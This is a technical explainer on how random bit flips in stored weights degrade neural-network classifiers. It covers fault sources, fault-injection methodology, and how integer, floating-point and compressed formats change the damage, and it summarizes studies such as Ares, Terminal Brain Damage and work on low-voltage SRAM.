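# Random Bit Flips in Stored Models: How They Degrade Classifier Accuracy, and How Compression Changes the Damage

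## How stored bits flip and how the damage is measured

A bit flip is an accidental change of one stored binary digit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Conventional computer systems depend on near-perfect storage, with fault rates of around 10⁻¹⁵, according to *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), an early large study of the subject. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a spoken digit, to one of a fixed set of classes, using thousands to billions of numbers set by training. Classifiers can keep working at much higher fault rates, because a small error in one of those numbers often leaves the answer unchanged. How many errors a classifier can tolerate depends on how its numbers are represented in bits, and therefore on compression. Engineers routinely compress trained models by storing fewer or shorter numbers. A compressed model has fewer bits that can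 flip, but each one may affect the result more.

The most common classifiers are neural networks. Their basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed and the hardware only reads them, so a flip in a stored weight affects every classification until someone reloads the model, while a flip in an input lasts only until the next input arrives. A model with W weights of b bits each occupies W × b bits. The image network ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, takes up 400 million bits at 16 bits per weight.

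### What makes bits flip

Engineers sometimes lower a memory's supply voltage to save energy, accepting that some bits will flip. Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on a processor chip, has tiny cells that vary from one to the next, and the weakest fail first as the voltage drops. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites measurements in which running SRAM at 76% of its normal minimum voltage cut the energy of each access by 56%, with more than 10% of bits wrong.

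Radiation flips bits when a particle leaves a trail of charge in the silicon. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) at Google tested one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam to find out whether it could work in orbit. They report silent data corruption, meaning a wrong result with no error signal, about once per 17 rad of dose. A shielded satellite in their proposed orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, enough for about nine such events. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a beam test of a small image classifier in which the chip twice returned wrong classes without any loss of service.

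Flash memory keeps its contents without power by trapping electrons, but the electrons leak. Dense flash stores several bits in each cell. *Cambricon-LLM* (2024), a design for running language models from flash, gives an error rate of 10⁻⁴ for a new chip with three bits per cell after some hours of storage, and more than 10⁻² for a worn one.

Accessing one part of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, can also disturb another part. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) lists three forms of this disturbance. RowHammer flips bits near a row that a program opens repeatedly, RowPress flips them near a row that stays open for a long time, and the recently discovered ColumnDisturb flips them in cells on the same column wire. ColumnDisturb can flip bits within 63.6 milliseconds, just under the 64 milliseconds that the memory takes to refresh all its cells.

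Field data suggest that the memory in AI hardware is more prone to errors than ordinary server memory. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) compare a fleet of conventional servers, which had 0.07 errors per memory device per month, with a fleet of AI accelerators using an older generation of stacked memory, which had 35. They caution that the platforms and workloads differ. Newer stacked memory corrects many errors internally, but Meta still counted 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors in a 54-day training run on 16,384 processors.

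### The independent-flip model

Most studies reduce all of these causes to one number, the bit error rate p, which is the probability that any given stored bit flips. They assume that p is the same for every bit and that flips are independent. *SANAI* (2026), which describes a scheme for protecting stored weights, uses the information theory term for this error model, "binary symmetric channel". "Symmetric" means that a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1. In a stored model of N bits, the expected number of flips is Np, and the probability that no bit flips is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Np) when p is small.

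*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes this fault model as a first-order abstraction that suits isolated upsets and memories whose layout scatters neighbouring cells across unrelated weights. Many real faults don't fit it. A stuck cell returns the same value whatever the hardware writes to it, so it causes an error only when the correct bit is the opposite value, and reloading the model does not fix it. Stored 0s and 1s are also not always equally likely to flip. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports different low-voltage error rates for the two, measured on a 28-nanometre chip. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports flips only from 1 to 0, in as many as 3,072 rows at once.

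Bursts are perhaps the most important exception. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulate each particle strike as a contiguous run of m flipped bits, with probability proportional to m^(−2.2) for m up to 256. About a third of their strikes flip more than one bit, and the mean is 2.65 bits. Ko and colleagues also list DRAM faults that corrupt up to 16 or 32 neighbouring bits, or an entire block.

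Ten independent flips in a large model will almost certainly land in ten different weights, whereas a burst of ten lands in two or three adjacent 8-bit weights, which may well feed the same neuron. Bacellar and colleagues warn that correlated faults can distort a whole layer more than the independent model predicts. Accuracy measured with independent flips is therefore better evidence of which of two models is sturdier than of how often a particular chip will fail.

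### Number formats, compression and error correction

Integer weights are usually stored in two's complement. The lower seven bits of an 8-bit integer are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit is worth −128. The number 5 is 00000101, so flipping its lowest bit gives 4 and flipping its highest gives −123. Fixed-point numbers use the same layout with an implied binary point, so some bits represent fractions.

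Floating-point numbers have three fields: a sign bit s, an exponent e and a fraction m. The common 32-bit format, FP32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16, a 16-bit format popular in AI, keeps all 8 exponent bits and cuts the fraction to 7. In both, an ordinary value equals (−1)ˢ × 2^(e−127) × 1.m, where 1.m is a binary number between 1 and 2. Because the exponent sets the power of two, flipping one of its bits can change the value by many orders of magnitude. In an example from Ko and colleagues, 0.5 in BF16 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ when its top exponent bit flips.

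Quantization stores each weight as one of a few evenly spaced values, coded as a short integer. To recover the weight, the hardware multiplies the integer by a scale factor, usually shared by a whole group of weights. Going from 32 bits to 8 per weight cuts the memory to about a quarter. The scale factors are also stored as bits, but some studies, such as Ma and Bloom's, protect them from the simulated strikes.

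Pruning sets the less useful weights to zero and leaves them out of storage. The hardware then needs a record of where the remaining weights belong, and bits in that record can also flip.

Error-correcting codes, by contrast, add bits. The standard code for memory, SECDED, corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two. It adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% extra storage. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note this overhead in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, where they argue that such uniform protection is wasteful for neural networks. SECDED is very effective against rare, isolated flips, but at p = 0.01 about one in six 72-bit words contains two or more flips, which the code cannot repair. According to Ma and Bloom, memory in the commodity hardware of small satellites often has no such code.

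### Running a fault-injection experiment

Fault injection means flipping bits in a stored model on purpose and measuring what happens. The experimenter first measures the intact model's accuracy on a test set, called its clean accuracy. They then choose a bit error rate p, copy the model, and flip each stored bit in the copy independently with probability p. They record the damaged copy's accuracy on the same test set, discard it, and repeat with a fresh copy and new random flips, typically for a hundred or so trials, before moving on to the next p. The result is a curve of accuracy against bit error rate.

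A variant injects one fault at a time. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this with stuck bits in a small digit classifier, one layer of which had 205,520,896 possible faults. Testing them all was impractical, so they drew a random sample of size

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² r(1 − r)))

where N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, t a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%) and r the expected share of harmful faults, set to 0.5 when nobody knows it. For a margin of 1% the formula gives 9,604 injections, and the figure barely rises for larger N. Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, point to earlier evidence that the formula is inaccurate for a whole network at once, which is why researchers apply it layer by layer. A 1% margin also says little about faults that are disastrous but make up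 only a thousandth of the total.

A few trials can be much worse than the rest, so it is useful to report the worst trials as well as the mean. In 100 trials on a small image network at p = 10⁻³, Reagen and colleagues found a mean classification error of 12.2% but a median of 6.8%, because a few bad patterns of flips raised the average. Ko and colleagues saw a wider split in ResNet-50 at p = 10⁻⁸, where most of 100 runs stayed reasonably accurate but accuracy fell towards zero in some. Even 100 trials can miss a rare failure, since an outcome with a 1% chance per trial will be absent from all of them about 37% of the time.

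Readers comparing studies should also check what the stated probability refers to. In *RAPID-DNN* (2026), it is the chance that a weight has exactly one of its bits flipped. A value of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a bit error rate of 0.000125 for 8-bit weights and about 0.00003 for 32-bit weights.

### What Ares found, and a later objection

Reagen and colleagues at Harvard built the fault-injection tool Ares in 2018 and checked it against a real chip whose SRAM voltage they could lower until bits failed. The chip ran a three-layer network for handwritten digits while on-chip counters recorded the error rate. The simulation then applied uniformly random flips at the same average rate. The simulated and measured classification errors differed by 12% on average. This supports the independent-flip model well, although the evidence comes from one small network on one chip.

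The researchers then injected faults into the weights of six networks. Accuracy held steady up to a threshold value of p and fell steeply some way beyond it. With all weights in the same 16-bit format, the highest p that caused no loss of accuracy varied by a factor of 1,500, from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16, a large network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN, a small digit classifier.

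Much of that gap comes from the difference in the networks' sizes. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, or 2.2 billion bits, so its threshold corresponds to roughly 9 flips. LeNetCNN has about 600,000 weights, or 9.6 million bits, so its threshold corresponds to roughly 58. LeNetCNN therefore tolerates six or seven times as many flips, and some of that difference may be due to its easier task.

*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) criticizes Ares and similar tools for treating all software variables, meaning weights and intermediate results, as equally likely to be hit. In a working processor the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, because a value that stays longer in the hardware has more time to be hit. *Thales* instead weights the accuracy after each possible fault by the probability of that fault. For the image network AlexNet, the conventional method estimated an accuracy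 drop of 0.7% after one fault, and the corrected method estimated 11.4%.

The objection is weaker for stored models than those figures suggest. Tyagi and colleagues studied flip-flops, the small storage elements inside a processor's logic, and assumed that error correction protects the main memory. Most of the extra damage came from flip-flops that control the chip, where a fault usually crashes it. Without those flip-flops, the corrected estimate was slightly more favourable than the conventional one. Weights stored together in one unprotected memory are exposed for the same length of time, so it is fair to start by assuming that every bit is equally likely to flip. That assumption becomes doubtful where some cells are known to be weaker than others, as at low voltage.

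### Comparing a large model with a small one

The VGG16 figures show how much a conclusion can depend on the basis of comparison. For example, a model might have 10 million bits and its compressed version 1 million, with p = 0.000001.

| Basis of comparison | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of flips | 1 flip | 1 flip |
| Same p | 10 expected flips | 1 expected flip |
| Equal memory at the same p | 10 expected flips | 10 expected flips, across the model and 9 million further bits put to use |

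Giving both models the same number of flips isolates the damage per flip, which is the expected loss of accuracy when exactly one random bit has flipped. Using the same p shows how the models compare when stored in the same kind of memory. As long as flips are few and their effects add up, the expected loss is then close to Np times the damage per flip. Suppose one flip lowers the large model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the small model's by 0.5. The small model is five times as fragile per flip. But at a p that gives the large model ten flips on average and the small model one, the large model loses 1 point and the small model loses 0.5.

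An equal-memory comparison accounts for other uses of the freed space, such as more weights, check bits, or spare copies. With three copies of the small model and a majority vote on every bit, an error survives only if at least two of the three copies of a bit have flipped, which has a probability of about 3p². Across a million bits, that lowers the expected number of errors from 1 to 0.000003 and still leaves 7 million bits free. This assumes that flips are independent, but a fault that runs down a whole column of memory could affect the same bit in all three copies.

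## What one flip does in each number format

How much one flip hurts depends on what the flipped bit is worth, and the number format decides that. Bacellar and colleagues work out the consequences for a single neuron, whose weighted sum is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x are the inputs, the w are the stored weights and n is the number of inputs, called the fan-in. Random flips turn y into y′. Their measure of damage is the expected squared error, E[(y′ − y)²], where E means the average over all possible patterns of flips. It is the sum of two parts. The variance measures how widely the errors scatter from one damaged copy to the next. The other part is the square of the bias, which is the average error over all copies. The calculation needs no dataset, so it describes the format rather than any particular trained network. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* did something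 similar for 64-bit numbers as early as 2013, when *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) modelled the error that one flip causes in such a sum.

### Integer weights

In a two's complement integer of B bits, flipping bit k changes the weight by 2ᵏ, up or down. This happens with probability p, so bit k adds p(1 − p)4ᵏ to the variance of the weight. Summing over all B bits gives p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3. The neuron multiplies each weight's error by the matching input, so the variance of y′ is

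p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)

For 8-bit weights, (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is 21,845. The top bit alone supplies three-quarters of that, and the top two bits supply fifteen-sixteenths.

The bias arises because a 0 can only become a 1 and a 1 can only become a 0. In two's complement the place values of all the bits add up to −1 (for 8 bits, 127 − 128), and the average change in a weight w works out at −p(1 + 2w). Flips therefore pull weights towards zero on average. For the whole neuron the squared bias is

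p² × (x₁(1 + 2w₁) + … + xₙ(1 + 2wₙ))²

For a single weight, the bias is negligible compared with the variance. With w = 5, an input of 1 and p = 0.001, the squared bias is about 0.0001 and the variance is about 21.8. The bias could matter only if it added up over a great many inputs.

### Floating-point weights

The parts of a floating-point number differ far more in importance. As Ko and colleagues show, flipping the sign bit changes a value by twice its size, while flipping a fraction bit changes it by at most half its size. Even flipping every fraction bit changes the value by less than its size. Flipping an exponent bit can change it much more. Flipping bit j raises or lowers the exponent by 2ʲ, which multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ. The top exponent bit in FP32 has j = 7, so the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

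FP32, like BF16, stores 0.5 with an exponent field of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the exponent's top bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the value jumps to 2¹²⁷.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 (FP32) | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit, 0 to 1 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit, 1 to 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit, 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Top fraction bit, 0 to 1 | 0.75 |

Only one of the 32 bits is disastrous to flip here. The same is true for most trained weights, because any value smaller than 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit. For values between 1 and 2, flipping that bit produces an exponent field of 255, which the format reserves for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), an error marker that makes almost every result computed from it NaN too. The 16-bit format FP16 has only five exponent bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹⁶, so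 0.5 becomes 32,768.

Bacellar and colleagues leave infinities and NaNs out of their averages, but the averages are still very large. At p = 0.00001, the expected value of a damaged 0.5 is about 1.7 × 10³³, even though the top exponent bit is intact in 99,999 of 100,000 copies. This average is far from the value in any copy that anyone is likely to see. For floating-point models, the number of top exponent bits likely to flip is a more useful measure.

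### Single flips in 19 networks

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of single bit flips on 19 trained image classifiers with FP32 weights. In eight small digit classifiers, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and retested the network after each flip. Doing the same for VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so in the larger networks they flipped only exponent bits, and in the five largest only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if a single flip in it could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy.

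In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable. Every harmful flip whose direction the researchers recorded changed a 0 to a 1. One digit classifier had 10,972 vulnerable parameters and 11,019 harmful flips, so nearly every vulnerable parameter had exactly one bit that was harmful to flip.

Only about half of the parameters were vulnerable because of the activation function, the operation that a neuron applies to its sum before passing it on. Most of these networks used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A huge negative weight therefore usually just makes its neuron output zero, while a huge positive one passes a huge value to the next layer. The nineteenth network used PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable.

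If 42% of VGG16's parameters are vulnerable, each through one bit in 32, a random flip has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious harm. Because the network has 138 million parameters, a bit error rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁸ would cause one such flip on average. By contrast, when Hong and colleagues converted a digit classifier to 8-bit integers, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49% to zero.

### Scale factors and zero-points

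Bare integers are rarely accurate enough in practice, so Bacellar and colleagues left them out of their experiments. The usual scheme, affine quantization, reconstructs each weight as S(w − Z), where w is the stored integer, S is the scale factor and Z, the zero-point, is the integer that represents zero. All the weights in a layer often share the same S and Z.

As long as S and Z stay intact, the expected squared error is the integer result multiplied by S². A flip in Z shifts every weight in the layer by the same amount, which adds the following term to the variance of the sum before scaling:

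(x₁ + … + xₙ)² × Var(Z′)

Here Var(Z′) is the variance of the damaged zero-point. A flip in S multiplies every sum in the layer by the same wrong factor. If S is a floating-point number, its exponent bits are as dangerous as those of a floating-point weight.

Such flips are rare, because S and Z take up so little memory. For a layer of N weights, the chance that a random flip lands in them is

(B_Z + B_S) / (N × B_w + B_Z + B_S)

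where B_Z, B_S and B_w are the numbers of bits in the zero-point, the scale factor and each weight. With 200,704 weights of 8 bits, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale factor, that is about one chance in 40,000. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that affine quantization is weaker than pure integers but sturdier "in expectation" than floating point.

A rare event can dominate an average, so rarity alone does not support a claim about expected squared error. If a neuron has 784 inputs, all equal to 1, and Z has as many bits as each weight, the weights contribute 784 equal shares of variance. The zero-point contributes 784² shares, which is 784 times as much as all the weights together. A floating-point scale factor also has the same exponent problem as a floating-point weight. The probability of a flip in a top exponent bit is a better argument for affine quantization. At p = 0.00001, a layer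 of 200,704 floating-point weights has on average two such flips. The quantized version has only one top exponent bit, in S, and it flips in one copy out of 100,000, so a hundred trials would almost certainly miss it.

### Whether fewer bits help

The integer formula seems to show that short weights are far sturdier than long ones, since (4ᴮ − 1)/3 falls from 21,845 at 8 bits to 85 at 4 bits. But it measures errors in steps of the integer scale, and with fewer bits each step has to cover more ground. If the weights span a range of width R, the step is R/2ᴮ. In real units, the variance of one weight is then

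p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × (R/2ᴮ)² = p(1 − p) × (R²/3) × (1 − 4⁻ᴮ)

For small p this is close to pR²/3 whatever the number of bits, except at the very short end.

| Bits per weight | Variance in squared steps, divided by p | Variance in real units, divided by pR²/3 | Mean squared error from one random flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21,845 | 1.00 | 0.042 R² |
| 4 | 85 | 1.00 | 0.083 R² |
| 2 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.156 R² |
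| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.250 R² |

Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the number of flips at a given p but doubles the average squared error of each one, so the total squared error stays about the same. The slight advantage at one and two bits depends on how one defines the range. If the lowest and highest weights stay fixed instead, the step is R/(2ᴮ − 1), and 2-bit weights have about 65% more total squared error than 8-bit ones.

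Communications engineers have long had an equivalent formula for digitized sound. LNTwww, an online course in communications engineering, gives the signal-to-noise ratio of a signal sent as N-bit numbers as approximately

1 / (2⁻²ᴺ + 4p)

The term 2⁻²ᴺ is rounding noise, which shrinks as N grows. The term 4p is noise from bit errors, which does not depend on N. A signal spread evenly over the range has a power of R²/12, and 4p times that is pR²/3, so the two calculations agree exactly for such a signal. By the formula, flips begin to add more noise than rounding at about p = 0.000004 for 8-bit numbers and p = 0.001 for 4-bit ones.

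By this calculation, integer models resist bit flips mainly because they have a limited range and no exponent. Having fewer bits contributes very little, since halving B at the same R leaves the variance almost unchanged, whereas halving R cuts it to a quarter.

### Storing the sign separately

The range has to cover the largest weights, while most weights are much smaller. Two's complement handles small positive and negative values badly, because flipping the top bit moves them halfway across the range. In sign-magnitude coding, the top bit holds only the sign and the others hold the size, so a flip that would turn 5 into −123 in two's complement turns it into −5 instead. For small p, the expected squared change in a weight w becomes

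p × ((4ᴮ⁻¹ − 1)/3 + 4w²)

For 8-bit weights, the expected squared error is p × (5,461 + 4w²) in sign-magnitude form, compared with 21,845p in two's complement. The sign-magnitude error is about a quarter as large for weights near zero, but this advantage disappears when the magnitude of w reaches 64, about half of the largest value.

In *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance* (2020), Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues tested sign-magnitude coding on the six networks from the Ares study, with weights in fixed-point formats. They ran 20 trials at each of 50 bit error rates to find the highest rate, p, at which the classification error rose by less than 0.5% of its original value. Sign-magnitude coding raised that p by up to ten times without extra bits. It matched, or came within 20% of, a simulation in which sign bits never flipped. Gains above fourfold suggest that the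 largest errors hurt accuracy more than the average squared error implies.

The researchers also trained the image network VGG12 20 times, changing only the random seed. The highest tolerable p varied between these copies by up to a factor of 4 with two's complement weights and up to 2.6 with sign-magnitude weights. If a study compares two formats using only one trained network for each, a two- or threefold difference may therefore result from chance in training.

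### The precision experiments

Bacellar and colleagues tested their formulas on small networks for four tasks: recognizing handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), items of clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting abnormal machine sounds. The standard network had FP32 weights and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 256 ReLU neurons. They changed one feature of this network at a time and ran about 100 trials at each bit error rate. The integer versions used affine quantization with one scale factor and zero-point per layer.

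Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy of the FP32 and FP16 networks fell to chance near p = 0.00001. Integer networks tolerated considerably higher values of p, and networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about p = 0.001, where the floating-point networks had lost roughly 62% accuracy on average.

The number of top exponent bits explains the floating-point collapse fairly well. The standard digit network has 203,530 parameters, so at p = 0.00001 an average of about two top exponent bits flip. The networks for keywords and machine sounds each take up 14 MiB in FP32, or about 3.7 million parameters, so an average of about 37 flip. Converting a network to FP16 doesn't change the number of top exponent bits, and the FP16 networks collapsed at about the same p as the FP32 ones. Each flip in FP16 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶ (65,536) instead of 2¹²⁸, but that is apparently enough to cause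 the collapse.

Bacellar and colleagues present their results as a ranking in which lower precision always means greater resilience. The fixed-range calculation explains why integers are more resilient than floating-point numbers, but it predicts little difference between 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit integers. Any consistent advantage for the shorter integers must come from something else that changes with the bit count, such as a narrower range of weights after quantization.

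### Why wide networks fail sooner

The researchers next varied the width of the hidden layer from 64 to 1,024 neurons. On MNIST at p = 0.00001, the widest network lost nearly 40% accuracy while the narrowest remained robust. They attribute this to the bias term, arguing that the signal y grows in proportion to the fan-in n while the bias error grows as n², so the accumulated error outweighs the signal in wide layers.

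That argument compares a squared error with an unsquared signal. If y grows in proportion to n, then y² and the squared bias both grow as n², so their ratio stays constant. The variance grows only as n, so it shrinks relative to y².

The bias is also too small to matter here. When top exponent flips dominate, every affected weight grows by the same factor, and the squared bias is at most about pn times the variance, or 1% for n = 1,024 and p = 0.00001. Besides, widening a single hidden layer adds inputs only to the ten output neurons, since each hidden neuron still receives 784 pixels.

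A simpler explanation is that wider networks have more weights for bit flips to hit. A digit network with W hidden neurons has 795W + 10 parameters, including one bias per neuron.

| Hidden neurons | Parameters | Expected top exponent flips at p = 0.00001 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50,890 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 256 | 203,530 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 814,090 | 8.1 | 0.03% |

Hong and colleagues' results fit this account. When they doubled the width of every layer in a digit classifier, the share of vulnerable parameters only fell from 50.2% to 50.0%, but their number rose from 10,972 to 42,812. Widening the layers left the damage per flip about the same and increased the number of flips.

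The widest network kept more than half of its accuracy with eight wildly wrong weights. Many of these weights probably had no effect. ReLU blocks most of the negative ones, and a weight attached to a pixel that is zero in a given image doesn't affect that image unless the weight has become infinite or NaN. Plotting accuracy against the expected number of flips instead of p would test whether only the count matters. If it does, the curves for different widths should roughly coincide.

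### Depth and activation functions

To model depth, Bacellar and colleagues assume that each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a constant λ² and adds new squared error ν from its own flips. After L layers the total is

ν × (1 − λ²ᴸ) / (1 − λ²)

or simply Lν if λ = 1. With six layers, the result is just under 2ν for λ² = 0.5, 6ν for λ² = 1 and 63ν for λ² = 2. Whether depth is dangerous therefore depends on whether the layers amplify errors or damp them.

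In their experiment, networks with one to six layers became steadily less robust at a given p as depth increased, which the researchers attribute to amplification. The number of weights probably contributes here too. If each added layer had 256 neurons like the first, a network with six hidden layers would have about 532,000 parameters, and so 2.6 times as many parameters and flips as the standard one. The experiment does not separate the effect of amplification from that of size.

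The evidence on activation functions is clearer, because changing the function does not change the number of weights. ReLU passes on a large positive error at full size. A step function outputs only 0 or 1, so an error either changes its output by 1 or has no effect. Its expected squared error is therefore the probability that the sum changes sign. Smooth functions with a limited output, such as the sigmoid and tanh, also cap the error. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed first and those with step-like functions lasted longest.

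Hong and colleagues had found much the same with single flips. In one of their digit classifiers, 50.2% of parameters were vulnerable with ReLU, 2.3% with tanh and 1.4% with ReLU6, a version of ReLU that never outputs more than 6. Putting ReLU6 into AlexNet after training cut the vulnerable share from 47% to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy without any flips from 57% to 40%. Capping each layer at the largest output it produced on undamaged data avoided that loss and still cut the vulnerable share to 5%. Such a cap limits the damage from a huge weight without changing how the weight is stored.

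### Electromagnetic pulses on a memory chip

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared number formats on real memory. They loaded the weights of four image networks into a 4 MB SRAM chip, one chunk at a time, and fired a single 300-volt pulse through a coil held 1 mm above it. They did not choose which bits to flip. On average, 6% to 7.5% of the bits changed, with little difference between formats. They then read the weights back and tested the damaged network on a separate graphics processor with 4,096 photographs from 1,000 classes.

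Nearly all the floating-point networks fell to about 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing. The 8-bit and 4-bit networks did better, although the result depended heavily on which part of the network the pulse damaged.

| Network and format | Accuracy with early layers hit | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
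| VGG-11, 8-bit integers | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integers | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integers | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integers | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

Undamaged, VGG-11 scored about 68% in every format and ResNet-50 about 75%. Integer weights did not protect a network when its early layers were hit. VGG-11 did well when its middle layers were hit, in large part because one of them has about 100 million weights. Breier and colleagues estimate that a single pulse altered only about 0.6% of those weights.

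As expected, the floating-point failures came from weights becoming NaN or extremely large. After one pulse, about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a chunk (roughly 13,000) were NaN, and the largest remaining values were near the format's limit. In FP16, only about 0.1% were NaN, but the range of the weights still grew about a millionfold.

These faults, however, followed a regular pattern that repeated from pulse to pulse, so they were far from independent flips. Many of the damaged bytes ended up as 11111111 or 11111110. In the top byte of an FP32 weight, either pattern produces an enormous value or a NaN. In the two's complement integer format that Breier and colleagues describe, 11111111 means −1 and 11111110 means −2, both very close to zero, although they write that these bytes push an integer weight to its maximum. The values this pulse happened to produce are therefore among the most harmful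 for floating-point weights but among the least harmful for integer weights.

The chip's size had the opposite effect. A 4 MB chunk holds about a million FP32 weights but four million 8-bit ones, so each pulse reached a larger share of an integer network. The experiment confirms that flips in exponent bits are dangerous in real memory, but because of these two opposing distortions, the gap between formats could be quite different under random flips.

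## Image networks in memory run below its safe voltage

In the Ares study, VGG16 could take only about 9 random bit flips without losing accuracy. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, trained an image network that still classifies about 94% of its test images correctly when about 440,000 of its 44 million stored bits are wrong. They changed only how the network learns and stores its weights, without error correction or special hardware, so that a chip could save energy by running its memory at a voltage low enough to cause bit errors. The work extends their earlier papers *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (2020) and *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*.

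### Voltage, energy and error rate

Chips built to run neural networks keep weights in on-chip SRAM, and memory access accounts for much of the energy they use. The energy per access grows with the square of the supply voltage, so at 83% of the normal minimum voltage it should fall to 0.83², or 69%, of its value at the minimum. This agrees with the roughly 30% saving that Stutz and colleagues give for the reduced voltage, at which about 1% of bits are wrong.

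The normal minimum voltage, V_min, is the lowest voltage at which the experimenters saw no errors. They measured 32 SRAM arrays of 4 KB each on a 14-nanometre chip, about a million bits in all, so "no errors" means an error rate below about one in a million.

As the voltage drops below V_min, the error rate rises exponentially while the energy falls only gradually. If the cells' failure voltages follow a bell curve, V_min lies far out in the upper tail, where only the weakest cells are, so each further step down in voltage multiplies the number of failing cells.

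### What the errors look like on real chips

An error map shows how often each cell of a memory flips at a given voltage. Stutz and colleagues used maps from three chips. On chip 1, the errors are scattered almost at random, and flips from 0 to 1 are about as common as flips from 1 to 0. On chip 2, the errors line up along columns, and at an error rate of about 1%, flips from 0 to 1 are four times as common as the reverse. Chip 3 has a similar bias.

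On a given chip, a cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage too. Different memory arrays have unrelated patterns of failing cells, even on the same chip. Cells that failed every time account for about 45% of the error rate on chip 1 at its lower voltage, but only about 10% on chip 2 at an error rate of 1%, so these figures do not clearly support the researchers' description of most errors as persistent.

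For most experiments they simulated 50 chips instead. They gave every bit on each chip a fixed random number between 0 and 1, and flipped the bit if its number was at most p. Every bit that flips at a low p therefore also flips at a higher one, which reproduces the nesting but not the columns or the bias.

### Why ordinary error correction fails

The usual SECDED code can repair one error per word. At p = 1%, a 64-bit word has no errors with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or 52.56%, and exactly one with probability 64 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶³, or 33.98%. The remaining 13.5% of words, each containing eight 8-bit weights, have two or more errors.

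At a 1% error rate, a word has 0.64 errors on average, and correcting every word that has only one error removes 0.34 of them. The code therefore lowers the error rate only to about 0.47%, even if the check bits are intact. Since the error rate rises so quickly as the voltage falls, a slightly higher voltage would achieve the same reduction. The check bits also take up extra memory, unless a scheme stores them inside the weights.

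A chip can also detect faulty values and replace them with zero, raise the memory's voltage during accesses, or store the most important bits in sturdier cells. Each of these remedies uses extra energy or chip area.

### Choosing a sturdier number format

The main test case is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing gives an error of 90%. The network, SimpleNet, has 5.5 million weights. Stutz and colleagues stored all the weights as integers and reported the average test error over the 50 simulated chips.

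They started with a simple scheme that divides each weight by a step size and drops the fraction. Both the step size and the damage from a flip depend on the largest weight the format must cover. They then changed one detail at a time.

| 8-bit scheme | Error without flips | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| One range per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
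| Range no longer centred on zero | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

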